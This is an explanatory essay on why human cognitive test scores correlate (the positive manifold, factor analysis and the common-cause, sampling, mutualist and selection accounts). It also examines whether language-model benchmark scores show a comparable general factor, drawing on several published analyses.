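# Why human cognitive abilities correlate, and whether the same causes operate in AI

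## What it means for human abilities to correlate

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. A person with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than most to be quick at arithmetic, to see how shapes fit together and to repeat a long string of digits correctly. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. They have confirmed it for more than a century but still disagree about why it occurs. The disagreement now matters for AI too, because observers often infer general ability from one impressive performance, and whether that inference is justified depends on why abilities correlate.

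A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At 0 the scores have no linear relation, and at +1 a person's score on one test exactly determines their score on the other. Most correlations between mental tests fall well between 0 and +1. With a correlation of 0.5, people who score higher than about 84% of the population on one test will on average be half as far above the mean on the other, which puts them ahead of about 69%.

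### Spearman's schoolboys

The English psychologist Charles Spearman first described the pattern in *General Intelligence* (1904), using data from a village school in Berkshire and a boys' preparatory school. For the preparatory school, he had the boys' rankings in classics, French, English, mathematics and musical ability, and he measured how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. All fifteen correlations among these six measures were positive, ranging from 0.40 between musical ability and pitch discrimination to 0.83 between classics and French.

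The samples were tiny. The figures for pitch come from the 22 boys who took music lessons, and by modern formulas a correlation of 0.66 in 22 people (Spearman's figure for pitch and classics) is compatible with a true value from about 0.33 to 0.85. Spearman was careful about what such numbers imply for individuals. He noted that the best musician in the school was far from the top intellectually, and that a correlation expresses "only a limited and precisely measured tendency". He was bolder about causes, concluding that dissimilar abilities correlate because they all draw to different degrees on a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets allow for more than one common function, a possibility his followers usually didn't leave open.

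Later data are far better. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between a wide array of human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* (Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues, 2026) pools 47,231 correlations from the manuals of 122 published test batteries, and every average correlation calculated between two types of ability was positive. *If you are good at one intelligence task* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) reports a study in which people did random subsets of 62 tasks. Of the 1,891 possible pairs of tasks, 98% correlated positively, and the mean correlation was 0.41. Even the task least related to the rest had an average correlation of 0.18 with them.

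"All positive" is therefore a slight simplification. In that last study, the 2% of correlations that were negative were close to zero, and *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and group intelligence, notes that archives of older test data contain plenty of low, zero and negative values. The tendency does not seem to be limited to rich Western countries. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports that all 55 correlations among 11 tests were positive in a sample of 217 Ecuadorian adults.

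### How factor analysis works

A battery of eleven tests yields 55 correlations, too many to take in at a glance. Factor analysis is a family of methods for summarising a table of correlations with a few unseen variables, called factors. A simple example is an invented table of four tests in which every correlation is 0.5.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Shape puzzles | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
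| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shape puzzles | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Digit memory | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Loading on the general factor** | **0.71** | **0.71** | **0.71** | **0.71** |

Suppose that each person's score on a test is the sum of two parts, one that all four tests share and one that belongs to that test alone:

score = (loading × general factor) + specific part

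The parts specific to each test are uncorrelated with one another, so any correlation between two tests must come from the general factor, which psychologists write as *g*. A test's loading is its correlation with *g*, and the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Here every pair of tests correlates at 0.5 and the tests are interchangeable, so each loading is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71.

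"Variance explained" follows from the same arithmetic. Variance measures how widely people's scores spread around the average, and the square of a test's loading is the share of that variance the factor explains. The square of 0.71 is 0.5, so in this table *g* explains 50% of the variance in each test and 50% overall. The other half reflects skills specific to each test, luck on the day and measurement error. In real batteries, Ilić and Gignac put the general factor's usual share at 40 to 50%, which leaves about half or more of the variance on a typical test unrelated to *g*.

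The method of calculation also affects the percentage. Many researchers use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance, including some of the variance specific to each test. For the table above, that sum captures 62.5%, although the correlations have not changed. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports 55% by principal component analysis and 40% by a factor model for the same four tests. The number of tests matters too. With 62 tests that all correlate at 0.5, the principal component's share drops to about 51%. Anyone comparing a figure for people with one for AI models has to check that both come from the same method and from batteries of similar length.

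### Narrow abilities, broad abilities and *g*

Real tables are less regular than the invented one. In Spearman's data, a one-factor analysis gives classics a loading of about 0.96 and music about 0.65. The product of these loadings is 0.62, and the observed correlation is 0.63. For English and mathematics the product is 0.60 and the observed correlation is 0.64, a gap that could easily be noise in so small a sample. In larger data sets such gaps persist, because the correlation between similar tests, such as two vocabulary tests, is higher than the product of their loadings on *g*.

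Psychologists dealt with this by adding layers. Niileksela and colleagues use the most common scheme today, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has three layers. The bottom layer contains more than 70 narrow abilities, such as knowing word meanings or holding a string of digits in mind. Narrow abilities that correlate especially well form 17 broad abilities, including short-term working memory, visual processing and processing speed. The broad abilities also correlate with one another, and *g*, the top layer, summarizes those correlations. The theory classifies abilities but doesn't explain how they arise.

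Two broad abilities will come up repeatedly. Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned procedures. In a typical test, people see a grid of patterns with one missing and choose the pattern that completes it. Acquired knowledge, which the theory calls comprehension-knowledge, is what a person has learned from schooling, reading and experience and can use. A vocabulary test measures it directly.

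In practice, it is hard to test reasoning separately from acquired knowledge. Niileksela and colleagues found that many tests meant to measure quantitative reasoning, a branch of fluid reasoning, used numbers and required some knowledge of arithmetic. For example, a number series may work as a novel puzzle only for someone who already knows how to multiply. The difficulty is worse with an AI system trained on an enormous amount of text, because the tester may not know which problems are new to it. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the language models they studied show intelligence or mostly achievement, meaning expertise picked up in training.

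### Three claims that people run together

It is easy to infer from the positive manifold that people have more or less of some general mental power, but this inference involves three separate claims.

The observation that test scores correlate across people is very secure. A general factor can summarise the scores mostly because they correlate. *What Can We Learn from “Not Much More than g”?* explains that if all the correlations in a table are positive, the first principal component must correlate positively with every test. The size of that component and how well a single factor fits still depend on the data. But a researcher who extracts a general factor from a positive manifold has mainly restated those positive correlations in compact form.

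Factor analysis of the same scores cannot establish the hypothesis that one thing in the head causes the correlations. General factors also appear in measures that few people would expect to have a single inner cause. *Person-Centered Study of Cognitive Ability Dimensions Using Latent Profile Analysis* cites a review by Ree and colleagues that found dominant general factors in personality, job satisfaction and leadership as well as in mental tests. The general factor's share of the variance in personality measures was 40 to 50%, which overlaps with its share in cognitive ones.

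The psychologists Warne and Burningham reanalysed data sets from 31 countries and found 96.9% of them consistent with a general factor, according to Utah Valley University's *UVU psychology research determines universality of intelligence*. The British Psychological Society pointed out in its account of the work that the factor need not be the same in every data set, though it considered a single shared factor the obvious explanation. Specialists also disagree about what *g* is. Spearman came to think of it as a kind of mental energy, others have proposed mental speed, and *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* calls its meaning "still the subject of a lively debate".

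### Differences between people are not a diagram of one mind

These correlations describe how people differ from one another. If everyone had the same abilities, the correlations would vanish because there would be no differences to correlate, but each mind would work as it did before. We can therefore say where a person stands on *g* relative to others, but it makes no sense to say that half of that person's vocabulary "consists of" *g*.

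In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) tested the distinction by having 101 adults aged 20 to 31 perform nine speed and memory tasks on about 100 separate days. They calculated correlations across the 101 people, as psychologists normally do, and across the days of each person's own record. The general factor was much weaker in the daily records, and the pattern of correlations varied from one person to the next. After the researchers removed the slow gains from practice, they found that using the correlations across people to predict someone's daily performance was no better, on almost every task, than guessing that person's own average.

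This result is compatible with a common cause. A lasting property of the brain that differs between people but hardly changes from day to day would produce strong correlations across people and weak ones across days, which is roughly what the study found. But the result does rule out reading the hierarchy of abilities as a description of how each person's mind works, with a general ability driving the broad ones.

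### Four accounts of the positive manifold

Psychologists and statisticians have proposed several explanations, four of which are relevant here. On the common-cause account, one property, such as a feature of the brain, raises or lowers all of a person's abilities together. On the mutualist account, abilities start out independent and come to correlate because each helps the others grow, as when reading builds vocabulary and vocabulary makes reading easier. On the sampling account, each test draws on many small mental processes, and any two tests share some of them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes the positive manifold under this account as "essentially a measurement artifact". The fourth explanation is a selection effect, in which the way people are chosen for the sample creates, hides or distorts the correlation.

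All four explanations can be true at once, each accounting for a different share of the correlation. Asking whether any of them applies to AI requires a rough idea of how a language model acquires its abilities.

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple calculating units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. The weights start close to random. In pretraining, a program feeds the network passages of text, has it assign a probability to every possible next piece of text, and compares the result with the piece that actually follows. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across a vast body of writing. The network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning from this single task, because all of them help it predict text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model makes many attempts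 at a task, a checking program or a judge scores them, and the training program changes the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method well because a computer can often check the answer easily. A developer can therefore train a model heavily in those subjects and very little in others.

Most people would expect a teenager who wins a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for the best secondary-school mathematicians, to learn physics quickly, follow a complicated argument and have an above-average vocabulary. The data support this expectation: in the test batteries that Niileksela and colleagues pooled, mathematics skills correlated on average at 0.52 with fluid reasoning, 0.43 with acquired knowledge and 0.40 with short-term working memory. Psychologists measured these correlations in people, so they may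 not hold for AI systems. Ilić and Gignac did find positive correlations between test scores across 591 language models, but this does not establish the cause, just as Spearman's correlations among schoolboys did not. It is therefore unclear whether an AI system that matches the medallist's score is also likely to be good at much else.

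## Do the abilities of AI models correlate?

The abilities of AI models do correlate on the benchmarks that developers commonly use. Several groups have repeated Spearman's analysis with language models in place of schoolboys and benchmarks in place of school subjects. Nearly all the correlations they found are positive, and many are stronger than those between people's test scores. But some of that strength comes from how the researchers assembled their samples. In one study, correcting for the steady improvement of models over time reduced the first principal component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. That is still a large share, but it is based on only 19 models and five benchmarks.

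As with people, the general factor describes differences between models, not how capable any of them is. A set of very weak models would have a strong general factor if those slightly better at arithmetic were also slightly better at history. Ilić and Gignac point out that AI researchers usually use "general intelligence" differently, to mean human-level performance.

### Two early studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models, released between 2020 and early 2023, on 27 tasks ranging from summarising news articles to competition mathematics. The scores came from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56.

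Burnell and colleagues extracted three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting text, as in pretraining). Together the factors accounted for 82% of the variance, and the researchers concluded that the abilities of language models are "not monolithic". But the factors correlate with one another, at 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 between comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 between reasoning and language modelling. The sample is so small that the true value of the last correlation could easily be zero. Broad human abilities correlate too, so the result leaves room for a general factor above the three.

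The three-factor result is also shaky. The data contain 351 correlations between tasks but only 29 models, and the three factors reproduced those correlations badly, scoring 0.70 on a standard index of fit where the usual minimum is 0.95. However, a second analysis, using a method better suited to small samples, found largely the same three groups.

In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac sampled 591 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and benchmark results. Correlations between the models' scores on 12 tests averaged 0.73 and ranged from 0.35 to 0.99.

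Ilić and Gignac expected to find four broad abilities under a general factor: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. That model failed because it produced negative variances for two of the four abilities, which is impossible. A single factor fitted poorly, at 0.81 on an index whose usual minimum is 0.95, and two factors reached only 0.87. They got an acceptable fit by combining a general factor with an extra factor for knowledge and reading, and by allowing three pairs of similar tests to correlate more than the factors predicted. They chose these additions after seeing the data. Their best-known figure, that the general factor explains 66% of the variance, comes from this adjusted model, but the average correlation of 0.73 doesn't depend on that model.

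Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests were more alike than those in a human test battery. Nine used questions from the same multiple-choice examination, MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects. The three tests of subject knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically the same test. None of the 12 measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Ilić and Gignac accept that this narrowness may have inflated the general factor, but reply that even the verbal tests in the Wechsler scales, a widely used human battery, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

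Part of the remaining gap arises because tests for people contain more random error, which lowers correlations. People tire and can't answer hundreds of questions on each subject. The observed correlation between two tests equals the correlation between the underlying abilities multiplied by the square root of the product of the tests' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. Ilić and Gignac give an average reliability of 0.88 for a Wechsler battery and a median of 0.97 for the AI tests. Dividing the observed correlations by these figures, a rough correction that they do not make, gives about 0.63 to 0.68 for people's verbal tests and 0.75 for the models. The make-up of the sample could explain a difference of that size.

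### Harder and more varied benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes correlations between newer benchmarks. It compares rankings, so a correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. The median over all pairs of benchmarks is 0.73 (Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as both 15 and 17). The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a benchmark in another category almost as well as on one in the same category. The correlation for a single pair is much less certain than the median, because Epoch AI required only five models in common for each pair. With five models, a correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about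 −0.4 to 0.98.

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index because benchmarks agree in this way. The index combines results on 39 benchmarks into one number per model. Its median correlation with the individual benchmarks is 0.90, and the lowest is 0.46. High correlations are expected because each of these benchmarks is part of the index.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what a single capability score leaves out. A principal component analysis of benchmarks from 2023 onwards gave one large component, which captured about half the variance and weighted every benchmark positively. The next component was barely larger than chance would produce. Models that scored high on it did relatively well at tasks such as operating a computer or playing the factory-building game Factorio, and relatively poorly at video tests, visual puzzles and research-level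 mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. The analyst inferred that Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model carries out a programming task over many steps, and that this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He left open whether the large component reflects one deep ability or the developers' decision to improve everything at once.

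With this many benchmarks, half the variance suggests an average correlation of about 0.5, which is close to the human figure and well below the 0.73 in Epoch AI's other analysis. One likely reason it is lower is that these benchmarks cover a broader range of tasks, including computer use, games and video. The true figure may be lower still, because many scores were missing and Epoch AI estimated each one from the five most similar models. Such estimates tend to make data look more orderly than they are.

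Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten recent benchmarks, including tests of competition mathematics, programming and instruction-following. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. The loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Multiplying the loadings in pairs gives an average correlation of about 0.75, almost the same as among Ilić and Gignac's older models. Many developers were by then using reinforcement learning heavily for mathematics and programming, so the result counts against the idea that such training has broken up the general factor. It is not decisive, because the analysis pools stronger and weaker models without adjusting for release date.

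Haznitrama and colleagues also found a test that fits the pattern badly. They gave ten models the pattern-grid puzzles that psychologists use to measure fluid reasoning. When the puzzles came as images, scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. GPT-5 solved 28% of them and Qwen3-VL, a model that anyone can download, solved 49%, while people solve about 81%. Ten models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and the true value could lie between about −0.6 and 0.7. Still, the strong correlations in the other studies come mostly from text-based tests, so they may not extend to images.

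### Why models are not a random sample

A psychologist can in principle sample people at random from an existing population, but the only language models available to study are those that developers have chosen to build, release and test. These models are also closely related, because developers modify one another's models, copy one another's methods and train on much of the same internet text. In Burnell and colleagues' sample, for example, OpenAI and Cohere had made 17 of the 29 models. Standard formulas for statistical uncertainty treat each model as an independent observation, so they make the results look more precise than they are.

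Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models, many of them copies or slight modifications of others. They used a clustering program to remove the most redundant ones, then discarded models that had the same size and similar names. The remaining 591 models gave much the same results as larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415, which is reassuring. But two modified versions of one model can have quite different names, so both can stay in the sample.

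Families of similar models can inflate correlations. If every member of one family does well and every member of another does badly, the gap between the families raises the correlation between every pair of tests. There are signs of such a split in Ilić and Gignac's published figures. Half the models scored above 79% on the US history test, yet the average was only 65%, and the scores were more spread out towards both ends than a distribution with a single peak allows. The models probably fell into two groups, one of them scoring not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A model that can't handle the multiple-choice format will do badly on all nine MMLU-based tests, whatever it knows about history or medicine.

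### Removing the trend over time

Among schoolchildren of mixed ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Samples of AI models have the same problem when they mix old and new models. Suppose that skill in mathematics and knowledge of history were unrelated among models released in the same month, but that both rose every year. A sample covering several years would still show a strong correlation, because old models would be poor at both and new models good at both.

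*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half the cells in the table are empty, because early models were not tested on newer benchmarks and developers stop reporting scores on older ones. The main analysis therefore uses the 19 models that have scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren), MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming exercises). The first principal component explained 90% of the variance in their scores.

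Release date alone explained between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in benchmark scores. Progress over time would therefore produce a correlation of about 0.58 between these two benchmarks even if they had nothing else in common. As with loadings, this figure is the product of the two benchmarks' correlations with release date (√0.47 × √0.72).

Krakauer removed the trend by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only each model's distance above or below the line. A model above the line was good for its date. All ten correlations among these distances were positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component still explained 77% of the variance. In five human tests with the usual average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50, the first component would explain 56 to 60%. Most of the general factor therefore remains after the correction, and models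 that beat their contemporaries on one of these benchmarks tend to beat them on the others.

The correction is incomplete, however. It assumes that progress follows a straight line, but Krakauer found that S-shaped curves better describe the top scores on MMLU and GPQA Diamond. If several benchmarks share the same curve, the part of the trend that the straight line misses will look like shared ability. The correction also doesn't remove differences in model size, because developers release large and small models at about the same time. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores is largely a proxy for model size.

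### Is the general factor getting weaker?

Krakauer's title refers to his bolder claim that the general factor was strongest while all developers took the same approach, building bigger models and training them on more data, and that it weakened once they began to specialise. To show this, he divided the models by release date and analysed each period separately, using four benchmarks (the core five without GPQA Diamond).

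| Period | Number of models | Share of variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The final period begins with models that reason at length before they answer, such as OpenAI's o1. A real fall in the general factor at that point would mean that a model's skill in mathematics had become a weaker sign of its other abilities.

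Krakauer's data for this period cover only four models, which is too few to establish that abilities correlate. By a rough calculation that is not in his paper, four unrelated tests taken by four models would produce a first component explaining about 60% of the variance by chance, because with so few models some accidental pattern always dominates. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't test this period statistically, but he still treats the size of the second component, which he gives as 1.88, as a hint of a new dimension. That figure is too high. Each of the four benchmarks contributes 1 to the total variance, so the first component's 64% is 2.56, which leaves only 1.44 for all the others together. The correct value is about 1.41, which chance could also produce.

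The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is based on eight models in the first period and seven in the second. With GPQA Diamond included, the fall is from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Krakauer says that the trend over time can't explain the fall, because models within a period are only a few months apart. But the period with the strong general factor lasted 13 months, compared with six for the next, and he estimates that MATH scores were rising by 34 points a year. The longer period therefore contains a wider mix of older and newer models, which alone would raise its correlations. Krakauer checked that the first component in each period is larger than chance would produce, but he didn't test the difference between the two shares, which could be noise with so few models.

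When a benchmark is saturated, with the best models all scoring above 90%, the remaining differences between them are small and partly random. The benchmark's correlations with other tests then shrink, even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before. A weaker general factor among the newest models could therefore result from old tests becoming too easy for them.

Krakauer also reports a "Great Rotation", his term for a change in how the first component weights the five benchmarks when the model DeepSeek V3 is added to the sample. The rotation is 6.4 degrees, so the weights before and after are nearly identical (the cosine of the angle is 0.994, where 1 is a perfect match), and the change has little practical significance.

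### Do models trade one ability for another?

Krakauer also claims that beneath the general factor, "increasing capability on one dimension comes at the expense of another". This would matter a great deal if it were right. He removed the first component from the scores on the five core benchmarks and calculated the correlations among what was left. Seven of the ten were negative, and the average was −0.24.

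The average can't support this conclusion, because the method forces it to be close to −0.25. The following argument is not in Krakauer's paper, but it needs only his published weights. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, between 0.44 and 0.46. Removing the component is therefore nearly the same as putting all the benchmarks on a common scale and subtracting each model's average from its five scores. After that subtraction, a model's five remainders must add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on some benchmarks must be below it on others.

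A sum that is always zero has zero variance. The variance of a sum of five quantities equals their five variances plus twice the covariances of the ten pairs (a covariance is a correlation before it has been rescaled to run from −1 to +1). If each remainder has the same variance *v*, then:

0 = 5*v* + 20 × (average covariance)

The average covariance is therefore −*v*/4, and dividing by *v* gives an average correlation of −1/4. With *k* benchmarks the result is −1/(*k* − 1). The same calculation would give the same average for five columns of random numbers, or for the marks of schoolchildren whose abilities all helped one another. Krakauer's −0.24 follows from the arithmetic, and differs slightly from −1/4 because the weights and variances are not exactly equal.

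He also notes that four pairs of benchmarks stayed negatively correlated in two successive periods, and takes this as evidence of a real trade-off. But that analysis used four benchmarks, for which the forced average correlation is −1/3, so most pairs would be negatively correlated in any period.

The method does leave the pattern around the average free to vary. After Krakauer removed the first component, MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at −0.80. The benchmarks seem to form two groups, which he calls reasoning and execution. But the groups also differ in difficulty. Weaker models gain points on GSM8K and HumanEval while still failing most questions on MATH and GPQA Diamond. Stronger models gain on these harder tests when they have little left to gain on the easier ones. This sequence could produce the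 same two groups even if no ability got worse.

Krakauer's figures with only the time trend removed are evidence against a trade-off. GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, the pair with the correlation of −0.80, correlate at +0.47 there. Among models of the same date, those that are better at school arithmetic also tend to be better at graduate-level science.

A direct test would be to train a model further on one ability and see whether another declines. Burnell and colleagues' data come somewhat closer to this than Krakauer's, because they include which models had extra training in following instructions. Those models tended to do better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and worse on language modelling (−0.50). This compares different models, so something else about them may explain the result, but a trade-off is plausible, because training a model to give useful answers can make it worse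 at predicting ordinary text.

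## Four different causes can produce the same correlations

A common cause, overlapping processes, abilities that help one another, and the pooling of different groups can all produce the same table of correlations, so the table alone can't show which of them did. This is true whether it describes schoolchildren or language models. Statisticians call this an identification problem because the data fit several explanations and more data of the same kind would not separate them. Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, treats it as an example of an old problem in the philosophy of science, that the same evidence can support rival theories.

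Each of the four causes can produce the invented table, in which vocabulary, arithmetic, shape puzzles and digit memory all correlate with one another at 0.5. The constructions below follow standard models, but the four-test example and its arithmetic are illustrations and don't come from any published study.

### One table, built four ways

On the common-cause account, people differ in one underlying property, such as how fast their nerves conduct signals. The general factor in the earlier one-factor equation represents that property, and loadings of √0.5 (about 0.71) again give every pair of tests a correlation of 0.5.

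The sampling account needs no such property. Suppose that a mind contains 1,000 small processes that vary independently and equally from person to person, and that each test score is the sum of a random 500 of them. Any two tests will have about 250 processes in common. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, worked out the resulting correlation using dice. If someone throws a handful of dice, leaves some lying and throws others to make up a second total, the two totals correlate at

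*r* = shared dice / √(*n*₁ × *n*₂)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of dice in each total. Only the shared dice make the totals rise and fall together, while all the dice in a total add to its spread. With 250 shared processes and 500 in each test, the correlation is 250/500 = 0.5.

The same formula covers tests that draw on different fractions of the mind. If there are *N* processes and two tests use random fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of them, the tests share about *Np*₁*p*₂ processes, and

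*r* = *Np*₁*p*₂ / √(*Np*₁ × *Np*₂) = √(*p*₁*p*₂)

This correlation is the product of √*p*₁ and √*p*₂, just as the correlation in a one-factor model is the product of two loadings. A test that uses 80% of the processes will therefore appear to have a loading of 0.89 on a general factor, and one that uses 20% a loading of 0.45.

On the mutualist account, each ability has its own capacity, which limits how far it would develop unaided, and the four capacities are unrelated. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, show that growth stops when every ability equals its own capacity plus the help it receives from the others. In matrix notation,

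*x* = (*I* − *M*)⁻¹*K*

where *x* lists the final abilities, *K* lists the capacities, *M* contains the strength of help between each pair (the coupling) and *I* is the identity matrix. If all the couplings among four abilities have the same value *c*, the equation reduces to

ability 1 = *a* × (its own capacity) + *b* × (sum of the other three capacities)

with *a* = (1 − 2*c*)/[(1 + *c*)(1 − 3*c*)] and *b* = *c*/[(1 + *c*)(1 − 3*c*)]. When the capacities vary equally, any two abilities correlate at (2*ab* + 2*b*²)/(*a*² + 3*b*²). Setting this to 0.5 gives *b*/*a* = √5 − 2, or about 0.24, and a coupling of about 0.16. With more abilities, weaker help is enough. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 16 processes with a coupling of 0.05 and also got correlations close to 0.5.

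Selection can produce the same correlations between unrelated abilities. Suppose a researcher recruits half the sample from a university that admits people on all four abilities and half from a clinic for people who have difficulty with all four. Within each group, the abilities are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, but the university group averages 2 standard deviations higher on every test. Each group's average is therefore 1 away from the overall mean, which raises the variance of each test to 2 and gives every pair of tests a covariance of 1, so the correlation between any two tests is 1/2.

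A factor analyst given these tables without an explanation would report that each one has a general factor that explains half the variance, with a loading of 0.71 for every test.

### Why a better fit does not settle it

Real batteries have more tests and less regular correlations, but Thomson showed that the wrong accounts are still hard to rule out, even with a large data set. He calculated two tables of correlations for ten imaginary tests. In one, 19 dice counted towards every test and so acted as a general factor. In the other, no die counted towards more than five tests. The correlations in the two tables differed by only 0.016 on average, and Thomson estimated that telling them apart would require testing more than 1,000 people.

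Thomson and his students then threw 145 dice 36 times to simulate 36 boys taking the ten tests, with no general factor affecting their scores. The results still passed the check that Spearman had used to establish a general factor. Thomson had arranged the overlaps deliberately, but the formula for random fractions gives the same pattern when there are many processes. He did not claim to have refuted general ability, and he said that the mathematics left its existence "an entirely open question".

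Later statisticians have confirmed this with modern methods. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) calls Thomson's and Spearman's models statistically indistinguishable, although they give very different accounts of the brain. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson's model merely restates Spearman's ideas from another starting point, and that Thomson himself did not claim it described how the mind physically works. The first objection is reasonable for correlations, since √*p*₁ × √*p*₂ has exactly Spearman's form. But a mind with one general property would respond differently to training or injury than a mind with a thousand overlapping processes.

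Mutualism is just as hard to separate from a common cause. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that equal couplings between abilities imply exactly the same correlations as equal loadings on one factor. Finding layers of broad and narrow abilities doesn't help much to separate the two explanations either. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 16 abilities in four groups, with couplings of 0.08 within a group and 0.02 between groups. A hierarchical model with four broad factors and *g* at the top fitted the results well, although the simulation contained no *g*. Some patterns of mutualism can be distinguished from a common cause. For example, if the abilities help one another in a circle, no factor model is equivalent.

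A high loading on the general factor is also a poor guide to the direction of cause and effect between abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues ran one simulation in which a single process strongly helped all the others, and another in which all the others strongly helped it. That process had the highest loading in both simulations. Fluid reasoning may therefore have a high loading because it builds up the other abilities or because it benefits from them.

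*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* also reports that a mutualist network fitted scores on a widely used battery of cognitive tests for adults better than a standard hierarchical model with *g*. This is evidence against that particular hierarchy, but only weak evidence against a common cause. A factor model with enough factors can reproduce any correlation table, and so can a network with enough links, so a better fit for one specific model doesn't establish which explanation is right.

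Individual scores contain information that the correlations leave out, and this is most useful for detecting selection. In the example of the university and the clinic, the correlations vanish when the researcher analyses the groups separately. Even someone who didn't know there were two groups might notice them by adding up the four test scores. Each test's scores would form a single broad peak, but the totals would form two clear humps, because the group averages are 4 within-group standard deviations apart. *Factor Models in Statistics* points out that every one-factor model has a two-group counterpart with the same averages and correlations, and raises the question of whether finer details of the data could distinguish them. In this example they can, but many small groups, or two groups closer together, would blur into one hump.

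But something must have made the groups different. If one group went to better schools that improved all four abilities, schooling is a common cause, and the researcher has sampled people who had more or less of it. Selection is the better description when the researcher, or whoever admitted people to the groups, chose them by their scores. Selection and common causes are also hard to separate in AI models, because a gap between two model families may reflect both which models were sampled and a real difference in how developers built them.

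*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) tentatively suggests a geometric way to detect sampling. If one factor caused everything except random noise, people's noise-free scores on several tests would lie along a single line, whereas many sampled processes could scatter them in any direction. But each real test also measures lasting skills specific to it, which would scatter the scores even if there were a common cause.

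### What happens to the other tests when one improves

The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict when someone changes one ability and measures the rest. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* compares a common cause to the temperature of a room, which determines the readings of several thermometers. Holding one thermometer in a warm hand raises its reading but not the others. Similarly, a course that teaches only tricks specific to arithmetic tests doesn't change the common cause, so the other three scores stay the same. They also stay the same if selection produced the correlations, because the abilities never influenced one another.

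Suppose sampling is the cause, and training improves every process the arithmetic test uses by the same amount. Each other test uses half of those processes, so it gains half as much as arithmetic.

Suppose that, under mutualism, training raises the capacity behind arithmetic by one unit. Arithmetic rises by 1 at first, which raises each of the other three abilities by 0.16. Those three gains then add about 0.08 to arithmetic and, because the three abilities also raise one another, about 0.05 to each of them. Each further round adds less, and the total gains settle at about 1.13 for arithmetic and 0.27 for each of the others.

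| Account | What the training improves | Gain on the trained test | Gain on each other test | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Only the skill specific to the test | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Common cause | The common property itself | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sampling | Every process the test uses | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mutualism | The capacity behind one ability | 1.13 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Selection | The trained ability | 1 | 0 | 0 |

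The transfer ratio is the gain on an untrained test divided by the gain on the trained one. The correlation is 0.5 in all five rows, so we can't predict how much transfer to expect from the size of a correlation.

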